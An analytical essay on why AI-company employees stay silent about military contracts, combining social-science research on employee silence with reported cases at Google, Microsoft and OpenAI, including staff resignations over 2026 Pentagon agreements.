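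Outsiders could easily misread the result. Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99, all of whom end up rioting. If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the riot ends after one person breaks a window. He noted that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a madman, though the two crowds are almost identical. Someone who compares a petition with thousands of names to a later one with a thousand could similarly overestimate how much the two groups of employees differ.

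The outcome in a real office probably depends less on any one person than this model implies. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) re-examined the model and found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the group more predictable. Someone who signs on impulse, before her threshold is met, can add the signature that people with higher thresholds were waiting for. They also studied conditions in which collective action succeeds even though the group has only a weak interest in the outcome. So a long list of signatures could include many people who signed mainly because their friends had.

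The model assumes that people can see how many others have joined. Before anyone signs, people have to guess how many others would, and they may be badly wrong because everyone else is hiding what they think. Kuran calls it preference falsification when people express a different preference in public than they would in a secret ballot. His main example is Iran. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled, a CIA study found the country stable and his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that the Shah could be toppled.

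A manager who has received no complaints about a contract may be as wrong as the CIA was, and so may the staff. When a researcher who objects keeps quiet, her colleagues become a little more confident that nobody minds, and their silence then strengthens her belief that she is the only one who does.

If an anonymous poll showed the ten researchers that seven of them opposed the contract, the terms would stay the same, but each of the seven would know she was unlikely to be alone if she objected. If the poll showed two opponents, those two would probably say less than before. That would be fair in one respect, since management would be right to think that most of the team accepted the contract.

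The comparison with revolutions no longer holds once people have spoken. In Kuran's model, power shifts when enough people change sides, but a company's chief executive can still accept the contract even if all ten researchers sign. Having more signatories makes each one safer, but it improves the chance of success only if the executives care about losing them.

### What employees say about their silence

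In a theoretical paper in 2000, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that silence spreads through an organisation as employees compare experiences, watch what happens to others and come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous, useless or both. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, an account of this work, cites an Industry Week survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought that their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

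In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) asked 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, advertising and other industries about concerns they had kept from their bosses. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to raise something they considered important. About half of the 40 were generally comfortable speaking up, and nearly a quarter said flatly that they weren't.

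Most of the others could speak only to certain people or about certain subjects. They could usually discuss a specific task or project, but not wider concerns about the organisation. If AI companies are similar, an employee might tell a manager that a model misreads blurred images, but not that the company shouldn't sell it to the military. The manager could then hear plenty of technical criticism and wrongly conclude that his staff would tell him if they opposed the contract.

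People cited fear of being seen as a complainer or a troublemaker, and of damaging relationships they valued, more often than fear of dismissal. One man in information systems said he was called a troublemaker after raising a concern about company policies, and became a "yes man" because he couldn't risk losing his job. *C* in the inequality therefore includes years of being seen as difficult in meetings, which rules against unfair dismissal do little to prevent.

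The interviews are better evidence of why employees stay silent than of how many do. Milliken and colleagues recruited from part-time MBA classes and told the students what the study was about, so people who had kept quiet at work may have been more likely to volunteer. The participants had also spent an average of four years in their jobs, which gave them many chances to keep quiet at least once.

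In surveys about more routine matters, employees cite futility more often than fear as a reason for staying silent. In the 2009 Cornell National Social Survey, 26% of respondents said they had withheld information about problems or ideas because raising them seemed futile, and 20% because they feared the consequences. Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don’t Speak Up at Work?* (2015) quotes these figures from the management researchers James Detert and Ethan Burris, who also found that futility was 1.8 times as common a reason as fear in a large multinational. Detert, Burris and Harrison stress that the fear concerned ordinary suggestions, not just allegations of crime.

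The two sets of findings are compatible. People may not mention a clumsy procedure because they think nobody will fix it, but may hesitate to raise an important problem because they worry about what others will think of them. An objection to a military contract is both important and unlikely to succeed, so both reasons could apply.

Some employees stay silent without consciously weighing whether to speak up. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) examines beliefs that employees take for granted about when speaking up is risky or improper. The research began with interviews at a large corporation, followed by a survey to see whether the same beliefs were common elsewhere. Two further studies developed measures for five of the beliefs, and these measures helped predict silence even after accounting for other explanations. One of the beliefs is that speaking up will hurt your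 career. Another is that managers feel they own the current way of doing things and will take criticism of it as an attack.

A third belief is that you shouldn't raise a problem without proof or a clear solution. That may be good professional manners in most engineering work, but a researcher who can't see how the military uses her model can't get proof of misuse. If she follows the rule, she will say nothing about a classified deployment, however worried she is.

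Detert and Edmondson noted that people don't always experience this reluctance as fear. Sometimes "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place", they wrote in a passage that Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes. A Google DeepMind researcher described something similar in late 2023, telling the journalist Garrison Lovely that staff "don't talk about long-term risk… in the office" because Google was more interested in building the technology and in narrower kinds of safety. Lovely's account, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, mentions no threat. The remark sounds more like office etiquette than intimidation, though it is one anonymous comment about a different issue.

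Knoll, Neves and colleagues followed up the work on taken-for-granted beliefs in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, which studied 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 organisations. Colleagues tended to share these beliefs, and the shared beliefs helped explain people's motives for silence even after the researchers accounted for how open the team's manager was and how welcoming the organisation seemed. They cite Detert and Edmondson, and a 2009 paper on fear by Kish-Gephart and others, for the view that efforts to encourage speech may miss the subtler causes of silence.

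This supports the original finding but doesn't quite replicate it, because Knoll and colleagues measured why people stay silent, not how often they do. Their data also couldn't show how the beliefs develop over time. A team's belief that speaking up is improper might cause its silence or develop from it.

If the beliefs are partly a response to the workplace, managers can presumably change them, but not with a single announcement. Detert and Treviño's *Speaking up to higher-ups* draws on 89 interviews in two manufacturing and two research and development units of a high-tech multinational. Leaders at many levels, from direct supervisors to senior managers, affected whether employees thought they could speak up. A researcher with a sympathetic manager may still watch how a vice-president two levels up reacts to awkward questions about the Pentagon.

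Praising objectors for their bravery might not help much either. *The Courage to Be Candid*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports a consistent pattern in Detert's later research: the more courage people think an action takes, the less often anyone does it. That may be because people are right about which actions are dangerous. But a company that treats every objection as heroic also tells the rest of its staff that objecting is not a normal part of the job.

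None of these studies looked at an AI company. The research and development units at the high-tech multinational come closest, but they were not deciding whether to help a government choose targets. There is also reason to expect AI researchers to be different, because their employers badly need them.

### Are AI researchers too valuable to punish?

Lovely argues that these employees have power. The leading companies compete for a small number of people who can train better models, and have offered some of them pay packages worth as much as a billion dollars. A company that punishes one of them for objecting may lose that person to a rival. By this argument, *q* should be low, and *p* should be higher than in most jobs, because executives have to listen to people they can't replace.

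Some staff have started to act on this. In spring 2026, employees of Google DeepMind in Britain voted to unionise, partly because of the Pentagon deal. Lovely cites a Guardian report that they were considering "research strikes", in which they would hold back work likely to improve Google's main products but keep making minor updates so that managers didn't notice. The plan makes sense only if their work is hard to replace. But the secrecy suggests that they did not feel safe from punishment, and so were less sure of their position than Lovely's argument implies.

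High pay also gives them more to lose. Suppose a star researcher has $30 million in unvested shares, 20 times as much as the researcher in the earlier example, and only a 1% risk of losing them. Her expected cost is $300,000, four times as high. If she has a 20% chance of changing the decision, stopping the contract must be worth $1.5 million to her, exactly the figure her junior colleague faced before the pressure began. She is far more powerful, but no more likely to speak if the two of them care equally about the result. (The figures are again invented. Losing $1.5 million may also hurt the junior researcher more than losing $30 million would hurt someone who is already rich.)

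A rival might replace the shares a star employee would lose, which would make the threat of losing them much weaker. Moving might still not give her what she wants, because most of the leading American AI companies have accepted the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic is the obvious exception if she leaves over "any lawful use", but it can't hire everyone.

A company can also punish an employee without firing her, by giving her less computing power or excluding her from meetings where decisions are made. These measures are easy to take, hard to prove and unlikely to make the news. But companies do sometimes fire people who object. Google fired 50 employees in 2024 who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government, according to Lovely.

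There isn't much evidence that better-placed employees speak more freely in general. According to a summary of *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence*, Detert, Burris and Harrison found no statistical difference in withholding by income, education or gender among 439 full-time employees. A sample of that size probably included few people, if any, as well paid or as hard to replace as a leading AI researcher, so it can't settle whether such researchers speak more freely.

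Feeling powerful may matter more than being paid well in whether employees speak up. NYU Stern describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one across many industries, in which Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that feeling less powerful than others at work contributes to silence. A researcher who could easily find another job may still feel powerless in a room with the chief executive and his lawyers. Milliken and colleagues also cite older studies, which they call inconsistent, in which employees who were ambitious or didn't trust their supervisor were the most likely to filter what they told their superiors. The finding about ambition may be relevant to AI companies, which presumably employ many ambitious people.

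Lovely thinks the researchers' power is near its peak. They are trying to build systems that can do AI research, and if they succeed, their employers will be able to buy chips instead of hiring people. Writing in the spring, he expected this to happen after the end of 2026. But the prospect can affect researchers before they are replaceable. Someone who expects to lose her influence in three years has a good reason to use it now, but she also has a good reason to stay silent and protect what could be her last three years of very high pay.

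The effect of layoffs is less clear. The former Google employee who told Nolan that job cuts had weakened tech workers was describing the wider industry. Naked Capitalism's *Big Employers Using AI to Decimate White Collar Jobs* (2025) lists large cuts at Amazon, UPS and Walmart that the companies attributed to AI, but it is commentary and questions how well the technology works. Neither source shows that companies have become more willing to dismiss leading AI researchers. Layoffs seem more likely to frighten the researchers' engineering and policy colleagues, who would have a harder time finding another job.

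Bargaining power in these companies is very unevenly spread. If ten people could stall a major project by leaving and a thousand others could not, the average employee has almost no chance of changing a decision, however scarce "AI talent" may be. Management can also deal with dissent by keeping those ten people happy, which costs less than changing a contract. When DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, Google raised the pay and share awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed.

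Employees whose job is to object may not be the ones with the most leverage. A company could fall behind within months if it loses a researcher its next model depends on. Losing a policy specialist who thinks a contract is too permissive may not set back anything its executives measure, and it makes the contract easier to sign.

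## How do companies make objection harder?

A company can make it harder to object without threatening anyone. If executives delete a rule that a researcher would have quoted in her objection, the objection is less likely to succeed. If they close the mailing list where she would have found allies, she may have to object alone. Changes like these usually have an ordinary business reason, so it is often unclear whether executives wanted to deter objections or just accepted that as a side effect. Many of the documented cases come from Google, partly because its staff protested early and talked to reporters.

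### Deleting the rule

Google kept its work on Project Maven quiet at first. The Intercept (2019) reported that in September 2017 Aileen Black, who led the company's sales to the US government, emailed colleagues about "the need to keep Google under the radar". Staff found out, and in April 2018 thousands of them signed a petition asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the partnership. Some resigned. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported dozens of resignations. Gallagher and Bergen (2019), in *With Transparency Declining at Google, Internal Conflict Is on the Rise*, wrote of only "a handful" who quit over military work and a censored search engine for China. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June 2018 Pichai published a set of AI principles.

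In these principles, Google ruled out AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, for surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms", and for purposes that contravene international law and human rights. It also ruled out technology likely to cause overall harm, and promised to take on risky projects only where the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. It called the principles "concrete standards" that would affect its business decisions. The principles still allowed plenty of military work, including cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue. But on the day they came out, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told customers that the company would no longer pursue certain types of government contract (Greene, 2018, *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud*).

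Suppose in 2019 a Google engineer hears that colleagues are bidding to supply software for guiding missiles. She can email her director, quote the ban on weapons and ask how the bid complies with it. She only has to convince him that the missile is a weapon, which should be easier than convincing him that it is wrong. If he wants to go ahead, he has to explain why the rule doesn't apply.

In February 2025 Google deleted the bans on weapons and surveillance. An engineer who sends the same email today can no longer report that colleagues are about to break a company rule, as she could in 2019. She has to argue that the risks of the missile software outweigh its benefits, and her director can answer that the company weighed them and disagrees. Her chance of success (*p* in the inequality) is presumably lower.

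In *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the new principles, Google still promises to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether benefits substantially outweigh risks. The engineer could object that a use breaks international law, though she would struggle to prove it if the system runs on a classified network.

Google said in the post that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that democracies should work with companies to support national security. The post did not mention that Google was dropping its old bans. When the news agency AFP asked about them, a spokesperson referred to the same post, according to Fortune (2025). Senator Markey's office published a letter to Google complaining about the omission. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and co-wrote the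 post, later told Time that the change was not a compromise made to stay in the AI race. Lovely quotes him as citing geopolitical uncertainty and saying "we need to work with governments".

Google dropped the rule that kept it out of weapons contracts eleven months before Hegseth's memo, so it wasn't responding to the demand for "any lawful use". Its stated reasons suggest that it wanted more freedom to work with governments, and no evidence has emerged that it was trying to weaken its employees' position. The two aims are hard to separate, though, because employees could cite the same rule when they objected to those contracts. Google can fairly say that dropping a promise is more honest than keeping one it no longer means to follow, but it didn't tell people it was dropping this one, which would have been more honest still.

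Workers who joined the new union at Google DeepMind in Britain want the company to promise not to develop technology whose primary purpose is to injure people, which is close to the wording Google deleted. They also want each employee to have the right to refuse work on moral grounds, so that an objector could avoid the work without having to change the company's decision.

### Making it harder to find out and compare notes

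For much of its history, Google let its staff read nearly any internal document, including strategic business plans. This openness helped programmers borrow each other's code and let employee activists search for controversial projects and share what they found, which some of them called "internal journalism". Gallagher and Bergen describe how an employee named Rebecca Rivers looked into Google's work for US Customs and Border Protection by searching the company intranet for the initials of the agency and of Google's cloud service.

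In May 2019 Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, reminded all staff that they could lose their jobs for opening "need to know" documents without permission. According to BuzzFeed News' *Google Exec's Internal Email On Its Data Leak Policy Has Rattled Employees*, these documents weren't always labelled. The policy dated from 2007, and Google had updated it the previous October without emailing anyone. After BuzzFeed News asked about the email, Walker said that Google typically dismissed people only for intentional violations that led to leaks, privacy risks or harm to colleagues. One employee said that organising against Maven would have been much harder under these rules.

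That August, Google issued new guidelines for its internal message boards. Business Insider's *Google's new community guidelines tell employees not to talk politics* reports that the guidelines discouraged political debates and warned staff not to criticise the company's projects without "good information". Google also added a button for reporting posts. The company could see who had reported a post, but other members of the group couldn't.

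Under the document policy and the warning about good information, an employee shouldn't criticise a project until she knows enough about it, but she may get into trouble for opening the documents she would need to learn more. "Don't assume you have the full story," Google wrote in the guidelines. That is sound advice in general, but it also makes it easier for whoever controls access to the information to deflect criticism.

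In November 2019 Pichai cut Google's weekly all-hands meetings, where staff could question executives, to one a month and limited them to products and business strategy. He blamed a "coordinated effort" to leak the discussions, according to a Washington Post report republished by NDTV. Later that month Google fired four employees, including Rivers, for what it said were violations of its data-security policies (Bergen and Gallagher, 2019). It accused them of systematically searching for other people's work and sharing business information outside the scope of their jobs. The four said they had been campaigning against the Customs and Border Protection contract, and denied breaking the rules.

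Laurence Berland, one of the four, admitted looking at colleagues' calendars, but said they weren't private and he was checking whether Google was spying on activists. The following year the US labour board, which enforces employees' rights to organise, filed a complaint accusing Google of illegally spying on staff and firing two of them, Berland and Kathryn Spiers, Fortune (2020) reported. Its regional director wrote that Google had tried "to discourage employees" from legally protected activity. In July 2021 the board approved a private settlement between Google and Berland on undisclosed terms, and Google continued to deny wrongdoing, according to Fortune (2021). Neither the complaint nor the settlement proves the accusation, but the complaint is better evidence of Google's intent than the fired employees' suspicions, because a government agency filed it after looking into the matter.

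The closure of the mailing lists and the internal social network is harder to assess. Laura Nolan, the former employee who described it to the journalist Beatrice Nolan, said that Google had learned from Maven to "crack down on internal communication". She had resigned over Maven, so she presumably learned at least some of this from former colleagues. Google did not respond to the journalist's request for comment. Input separately reported that, soon after employees announced a union, Google asked people who ran email discussion groups to moderate "disruptive" language. Google replied that its moderation guidelines dated from 2019 and were meant to support "healthy and open discussion".

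Google had other reasons for wanting calmer message boards. HR Dive reports that a spokeswoman cited "a year of increased incivility" and said that staff wanted clearer rules. One employee wrote on an internal board that people wanted to do their jobs without having to "vote on petitions for or against Google's latest project". Some of the worst arguments had nothing to do with military contracts. In 2017 an engineer, James Damore, posted his theories about why women were less suited to engineering, and a conservative employee whom Google fired in 2018 complained of bullying. Walker argued that a company of more than 100,000 people couldn't give everyone the full context on everything. Google's cloud customers also wanted assurance that it could keep their business confidential.

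These reasons are believable, but a company can have them and also want fewer petitions. Gallagher and Bergen report that the protests led to some of the restrictions, because executives wanted to take away the tools of activists they thought were acting in bad faith. Google said it wasn't limiting anyone's ability to raise concerns. But some employees told the reporters they were afraid to click on documents from other teams, a fear Google called unfounded.

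Closing a mailing list stops employees from seeing who else objects, though it doesn't change anyone's opinion or make punishment more likely. In Granovetter's threshold model, each person acts once a certain number of others have. A thousand employees who would each sign a petition after fifty others had may never learn that the first fifty have signed.

### Firing protesters

Google's largest dismissal of protesters followed sit-ins over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that Google and Amazon signed in 2021 to provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. On 16 April 2024, employees occupied Google offices in New York and California for nearly ten hours, including the floor where the head of the cloud business worked. Police arrested nine people for trespassing, and Google fired 28 employees the next day. Google said the protesters had physically impeded other employees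 and kept them out of facilities (Alba and Love, 2024, *Sundar Pichai fires 28 Google workers for staging sit-in protest*).

Google would probably have fired people who occupied its offices for ten hours for a reason unrelated to the contract, so the firings are weak evidence that it punished the protesters for their opinion of the contract. One worker claimed that the protesters left as soon as someone asked them to, which is hard to reconcile with nine arrests for trespassing.

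The firings of people who weren't inside the offices are a better test of whether Google punished employees for their views. Two employees said that some of those fired had been outside, and that it was unclear how Google had identified participants, since security staff had scanned only some of their badges. The Daily Beast's *Google Fires 28 Employees Who Protested Israel Contract* cites a fired worker who had helped to organise the protest but hadn't joined the sit-ins. Helping to plan an occupation is still more than holding an opinion, but someone fired only for coming to show support would have reason to say that Google had punished her views.

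About 50 workers later complained to the labour board that Google had fired them or put them on leave for "participation (or perceived participation)" in a peaceful protest, according to Quartz's *Fired Google workers ousted over Israeli contract protests file complaint* (2024). The figure of 50 dismissals that others have repeated seems to come from this. If Google did make mistakes about who took part, other employees would have learned to stay well away from protests, including lawful ones.

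Pichai went further than banning sit-ins. In *Building for our AI future*, a note to all staff that week, he praised the company's "culture of vibrant, open discussion" but told employees not to disrupt coworkers, use the company as a personal platform, or "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". A manager can easily recognise a blocked corridor, but has to judge whether an objection to a military contract counts as debating politics. An employee who isn't sure what the manager will decide may not raise the objection. Pichai didn't mention Nimbus and may have had the same arguments in mind as in 2019, but his rule covers opinions as well as conduct.

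Google told reporters that Nimbus was "not directed at" sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence (Axios, *Google's idyllic campus image shattered by protester firings*, 2024), in effect claiming that the contract complied with its principles. The fired organiser said the protesters were holding Google accountable "for its own promises". Ten months later Google deleted the promise about weapons, so neither side could make the same argument now.

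Microsoft had a similar dispute in August 2025. Two employees joined a sit-in at the office of Brad Smith, the company's president, to protest against its work for the Israeli military. Police arrested them and five others, who were former employees and outsiders, according to Dawn. Microsoft fired both employees, and then two more who had taken part in encampments at its headquarters. It cited serious breaches of company policies and said the demonstrations had caused "significant safety concerns", according to The Times of Israel's *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company’s ties to Israel*. Smith said the company respected freedom of expression. All four had joined physical protests on company property, so Microsoft has a better case than Google that it was punishing conduct.

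Microsoft then did part of what the protesters wanted. On 6 August, before the sit-in, The Guardian had published a joint investigation with other news outlets into an Israeli military agency that was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft announced a review nine days later. In September, the company's president, Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that it had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit in Israel's defence ministry. Early evidence had supported the press reports (The Express Tribune, 2025).

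The journalists probably deserve more of the credit than the protesters in Smith's office, because Microsoft had started its review before the protesters got there. But Smith told employees he knew many of them cared about the subject, so pressure from staff may have helped. The protesters had demanded that Microsoft cut all ties to Israel, but it withdrew only some services from one unit.

Microsoft had a rule, which Smith stated as "We do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians." This gave the company grounds to stop once the evidence showed a breach, and it was able to switch off the customer's services. A company that has accepted "any lawful use" on a classified network would probably have no such rule to cite and no way to switch off the services.

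### Conditions on leaving

People who leave a company can usually criticise it more safely than those who stay, since it can no longer dismiss them. But in May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI required departing staff to sign an agreement never to disparage the company or reveal that the agreement existed. If they refused to sign, or signed and broke it, they could lose their vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned.

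Under OpenAI's terms, the researcher in the earlier example could lose her vested shares as well as her unvested ones. Suppose she leaves with $1.5 million in vested equity and is sure to lose it if she criticises a contract in public. If she has a 5% chance of stopping the contract, stopping it must be worth at least $30 million to her for speaking out to be worthwhile. That is 20 times as much as when she was an employee with a 5% risk of losing the same amount.

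Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, refused to sign. He risked losing equity that The New York Times later valued at about $1.7 million, but OpenAI never took it. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about it. Piper then reported that Altman's signature was on company documents authorising OpenAI to take equity back. He may have signed them without reading them closely. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements and dropped the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers.

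The purpose of these terms is clearer than in the other cases, because a promise not to criticise a company serves only to prevent criticism. Companies in many industries offer severance pay in exchange for such a promise, and a departing employee who refuses is no worse off. OpenAI, however, was threatening to take back money people had already earned. It may have been thinking more of disgruntled executives than of safety researchers, but it applied the terms to both.

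Nobody knows how many former employees kept quiet because of the agreement. Since it was secret, an outsider would have taken the lack of criticism as a sign that people left on good terms. The case is a fairly pure example of a chilling effect, because OpenAI apparently never carried out the threat.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way to take such concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who went public after other channels had failed, provided that those employees protected trade secrets.

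The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough, because these focus on illegal activity and many of AI's risks are not yet regulated. An employee who objects to a lawful military contract has the same problem. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. OpenAI had already withdrawn its exit terms by then, so those four were probably worried about more than the terms. OpenAI responded that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

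### Deciding who gets asked

Companies can prevent objections by hiding a project from employees who might object to it. Google did this with Dragonfly, its planned censored search engine for China. Executives briefed only a few hundred of the company's 88,000 staff, and told some of them that they risked their jobs if they discussed it with colleagues outside the project. The Intercept (2018) also reports that executives often avoided taking notes in important meetings. One engineer wrote a memo revealing that the system would track users' locations and share their search histories with a Chinese partner. When protesting employees passed the memo around, Google made them delete it, according to an earlier story in The Intercept (2018).

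A current Google employee told The Intercept that the leaders' "biggest fear was that internal opposition would slow our operations". If that's true, Google kept the project secret partly to prevent objections. The claim comes from one anonymous source, and companies also hide unreleased products from competitors and the press. But executives don't usually have to avoid writing things down to protect an ordinary trade secret.

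A classified contract gives a company a better reason for secrecy. The government decides who may know how it uses the model, and an executive who tells the whole staff could be committing a crime. This doesn't prevent the company from saying that it is negotiating or what limits it wants. Anthropic, for example, argued about its two limits in public.

Companies can also set up a review body and then not use it. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed that militaries would never use DeepMind's technology and that an independent ethics board would govern any artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. The board met in 2015 and, according to Lovely, never met again. After that, an employee who wanted to bring the board a concern would have had no meeting at which to raise it.

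The effect of reorganisations is more ambiguous. In the note that told employees not to debate politics, Pichai also moved Google's Responsible AI teams from the research division to DeepMind. He wanted them "closer to where the models are built". This makes sense because people who study a model's dangers should see it early, but the move also placed them under executives who have models to ship. It could make objecting easier or harder, depending on whether reviewers can take an objection to someone else if those executives reject it, which Pichai's note doesn't cover.

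In May 2024, the month Piper exposed the exit agreements, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups. A company might have good reasons to do this, but a researcher with a safety concern then has a manager whose main job isn't safety.

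More recently, two reports have suggested that OpenAI punished or held back staff whose views were commercially awkward. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a vice-president who led its product policy team, after she opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false". The public evidence doesn't show who is right. The timing is suspicious, but objecting is part of a policy executive's job, so nearly any dismissal of one will come after an objection.

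The other report, published by Wired in December 2025, cited unnamed people who said OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the economic harm that AI might do, such as lost jobs. Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left the company after telling colleagues that his team was drifting from research towards advocacy. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal message that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them. Nobody seems to have threatened Cunningham, and Kwon's argument is respectable. But a researcher who expects executives to shelve an unwelcome finding has less reason to spend six months on it, and if she picks another topic, the research won't get done.

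Neither dispute was about a military contract, but both suggest that ordinary commercial pressure to launch a product or protect a company's image can also deter objections. A policy team that has seen its leader leave after a dispute over erotica has reason to hesitate before objecting to work on military targeting, even without a memo from Hegseth.

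## What happened to staff who objected to the 2026 Pentagon agreements?

Google employees objected to a Pentagon deal for about two months before the company signed one in late April 2026. The most detailed account is *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, by Alex Turner, a research scientist who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind. He describes a campaign that began in January as an effort to stop Google from selling cloud services to the immigration agencies whose officers had shot two people dead. It grew into an attempt to keep Google from accepting "any lawful use" terms. The account gives only his side. He knows whom he wrote to and who answered, but his explanations of why senior colleagues acted as they did are guesses.

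### Google signed anyway

On 26 February, the day before Anthropic's deadline, Turner posted a message in a DeepMind discussion channel urging Google to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. Because he believed Google frowned on organising through large internal channels, he wrote privately to people who had reacted and asked them to sign a petition to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of its Gemini project. About 250 people signed within a day or two. The hearts gave a rough count of support to anyone who would sign only if enough others did, and leaving one carried very little risk because a heart is easier to explain to a manager than a signature.

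Turner picked Dean, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, because he thought Google could withstand losing a hundred engineers but not losing Dean. The two had lunch in March. Turner wanted Dean to threaten to resign if Google accepted the Pentagon's terms, but he has kept the details of their conversation private. He guesses that Dean never made the threat, because Turner would have expected it to produce at least some binding limits in the contract. Dean may equally have argued hard in private and lost. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that he left Google in August after 27 years. No public evidence ties his departure to the Pentagon.

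Other senior people told Turner not to worry, because Google's leaders shared his concerns and wouldn't sign an "any lawful use" deal. He circulated a memo arguing that they would. The people who reassured him may well have believed what they said. But such reassurance can stop objections without intimidating anyone, since an engineer who hears that a deal won't happen has little reason to oppose it.

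At the start of April, Turner wrote directly to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, proposing limits that Google could offer the Pentagon. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They eventually sent him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said he wouldn't hear back for months. Turner pointed out that the Pentagon wanted its new terms in every contract by 8 July, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. The senior staff never replied, though he acknowledges they may have had a legitimate reason. He doesn't describe any punishment for bypassing his managers, so the episode is better evidence that objecting was futile than that staff had reason to fear doing it.

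Other employees had organised a letter to Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse all classified military work. They wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). More than 600 people signed. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that over 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents did so openly. Turner signed too, although he thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong limit. Some colleagues who shared his view may have declined to sign for that reason, in which case the letter undercounts those who opposed the deal.

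The letter became public on 27 April, and news of the signed deal followed within about a day. Turner learned of the deal at 11:45 p.m. from a group on Signal, a private messaging app. He says Google never announced it internally. Nolan reports that the company did tell staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military.

### Four resignations

Turner called the deal "shameful" on X while he still worked at Google. He stayed for about six more weeks and left on 9 June without another job.

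René Mayrhofer, a Google director who worked on Android security, also resigned over the deal, saying that management had lost its moral compass, as Collins reported in TechRadar. A repost of a Business Insider article, *A Google Director Quit Over the Company's Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), quotes him as saying that "any lawful purpose" could include mass surveillance of EU citizens, including him and his family. Mayrhofer, a tenured academic in Europe, told Business Insider that he didn't depend on Google's money and didn't blame members of his team for staying.

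Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, said publicly that he was "ashamed" of the agreement, according to People Matters. He kept his job for months afterwards and resigned in early October. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*, which summarises a BBC investigation, reports his view that current models are "not robust enough" for military use and that Google appears to have little ability to track what happens to them after handing them over.

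Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned later that month. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids. By her account in HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, she first learned about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel, when Google fired the employees who had protested against it in 2024. She then spent a year campaigning against the contract. She had considered leaving after her maternity leave, but a colleague who was quitting on ethical grounds put her in touch with the people organising a union. A principled resignation can weaken a protest by removing someone who would have acted early, but this colleague recruited Liguori to take their place.

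Liguori co-organised a demonstration outside DeepMind's London office in February 2026, where banners included "No AI in the kill chain". While still employed at Google, she criticised the company by name to Bloomberg. The day after the Pentagon deal became public, she stopped working by using sick leave and holiday, which *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) calls a personal sick-out. When she resigned, she sent colleagues a letter urging them to "stay human". She has since said that staff should have gone on strike that year because petitions weren't enough.

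All four chose to leave, and at least three had publicly criticised the deal while still at Google. This counts against the idea that Google quickly removes anyone who objects to military work, but it is weaker evidence about whether objecting is safe for other employees. The company has good reason not to fire a researcher who is already talking to the press, and an employee can lose influence or a promotion without anyone outside the company noticing.

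### "People are scared of retaliation"

Liguori told the BBC that fear was common among those who stayed. "People are scared of retaliation and putting their career at risk," she said, and employees felt watched and unable to speak, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Google replied that it has dedicated channels where employees can safely raise concerns "ranging from business ethics to misconduct" and strict policies against retaliation of any kind.

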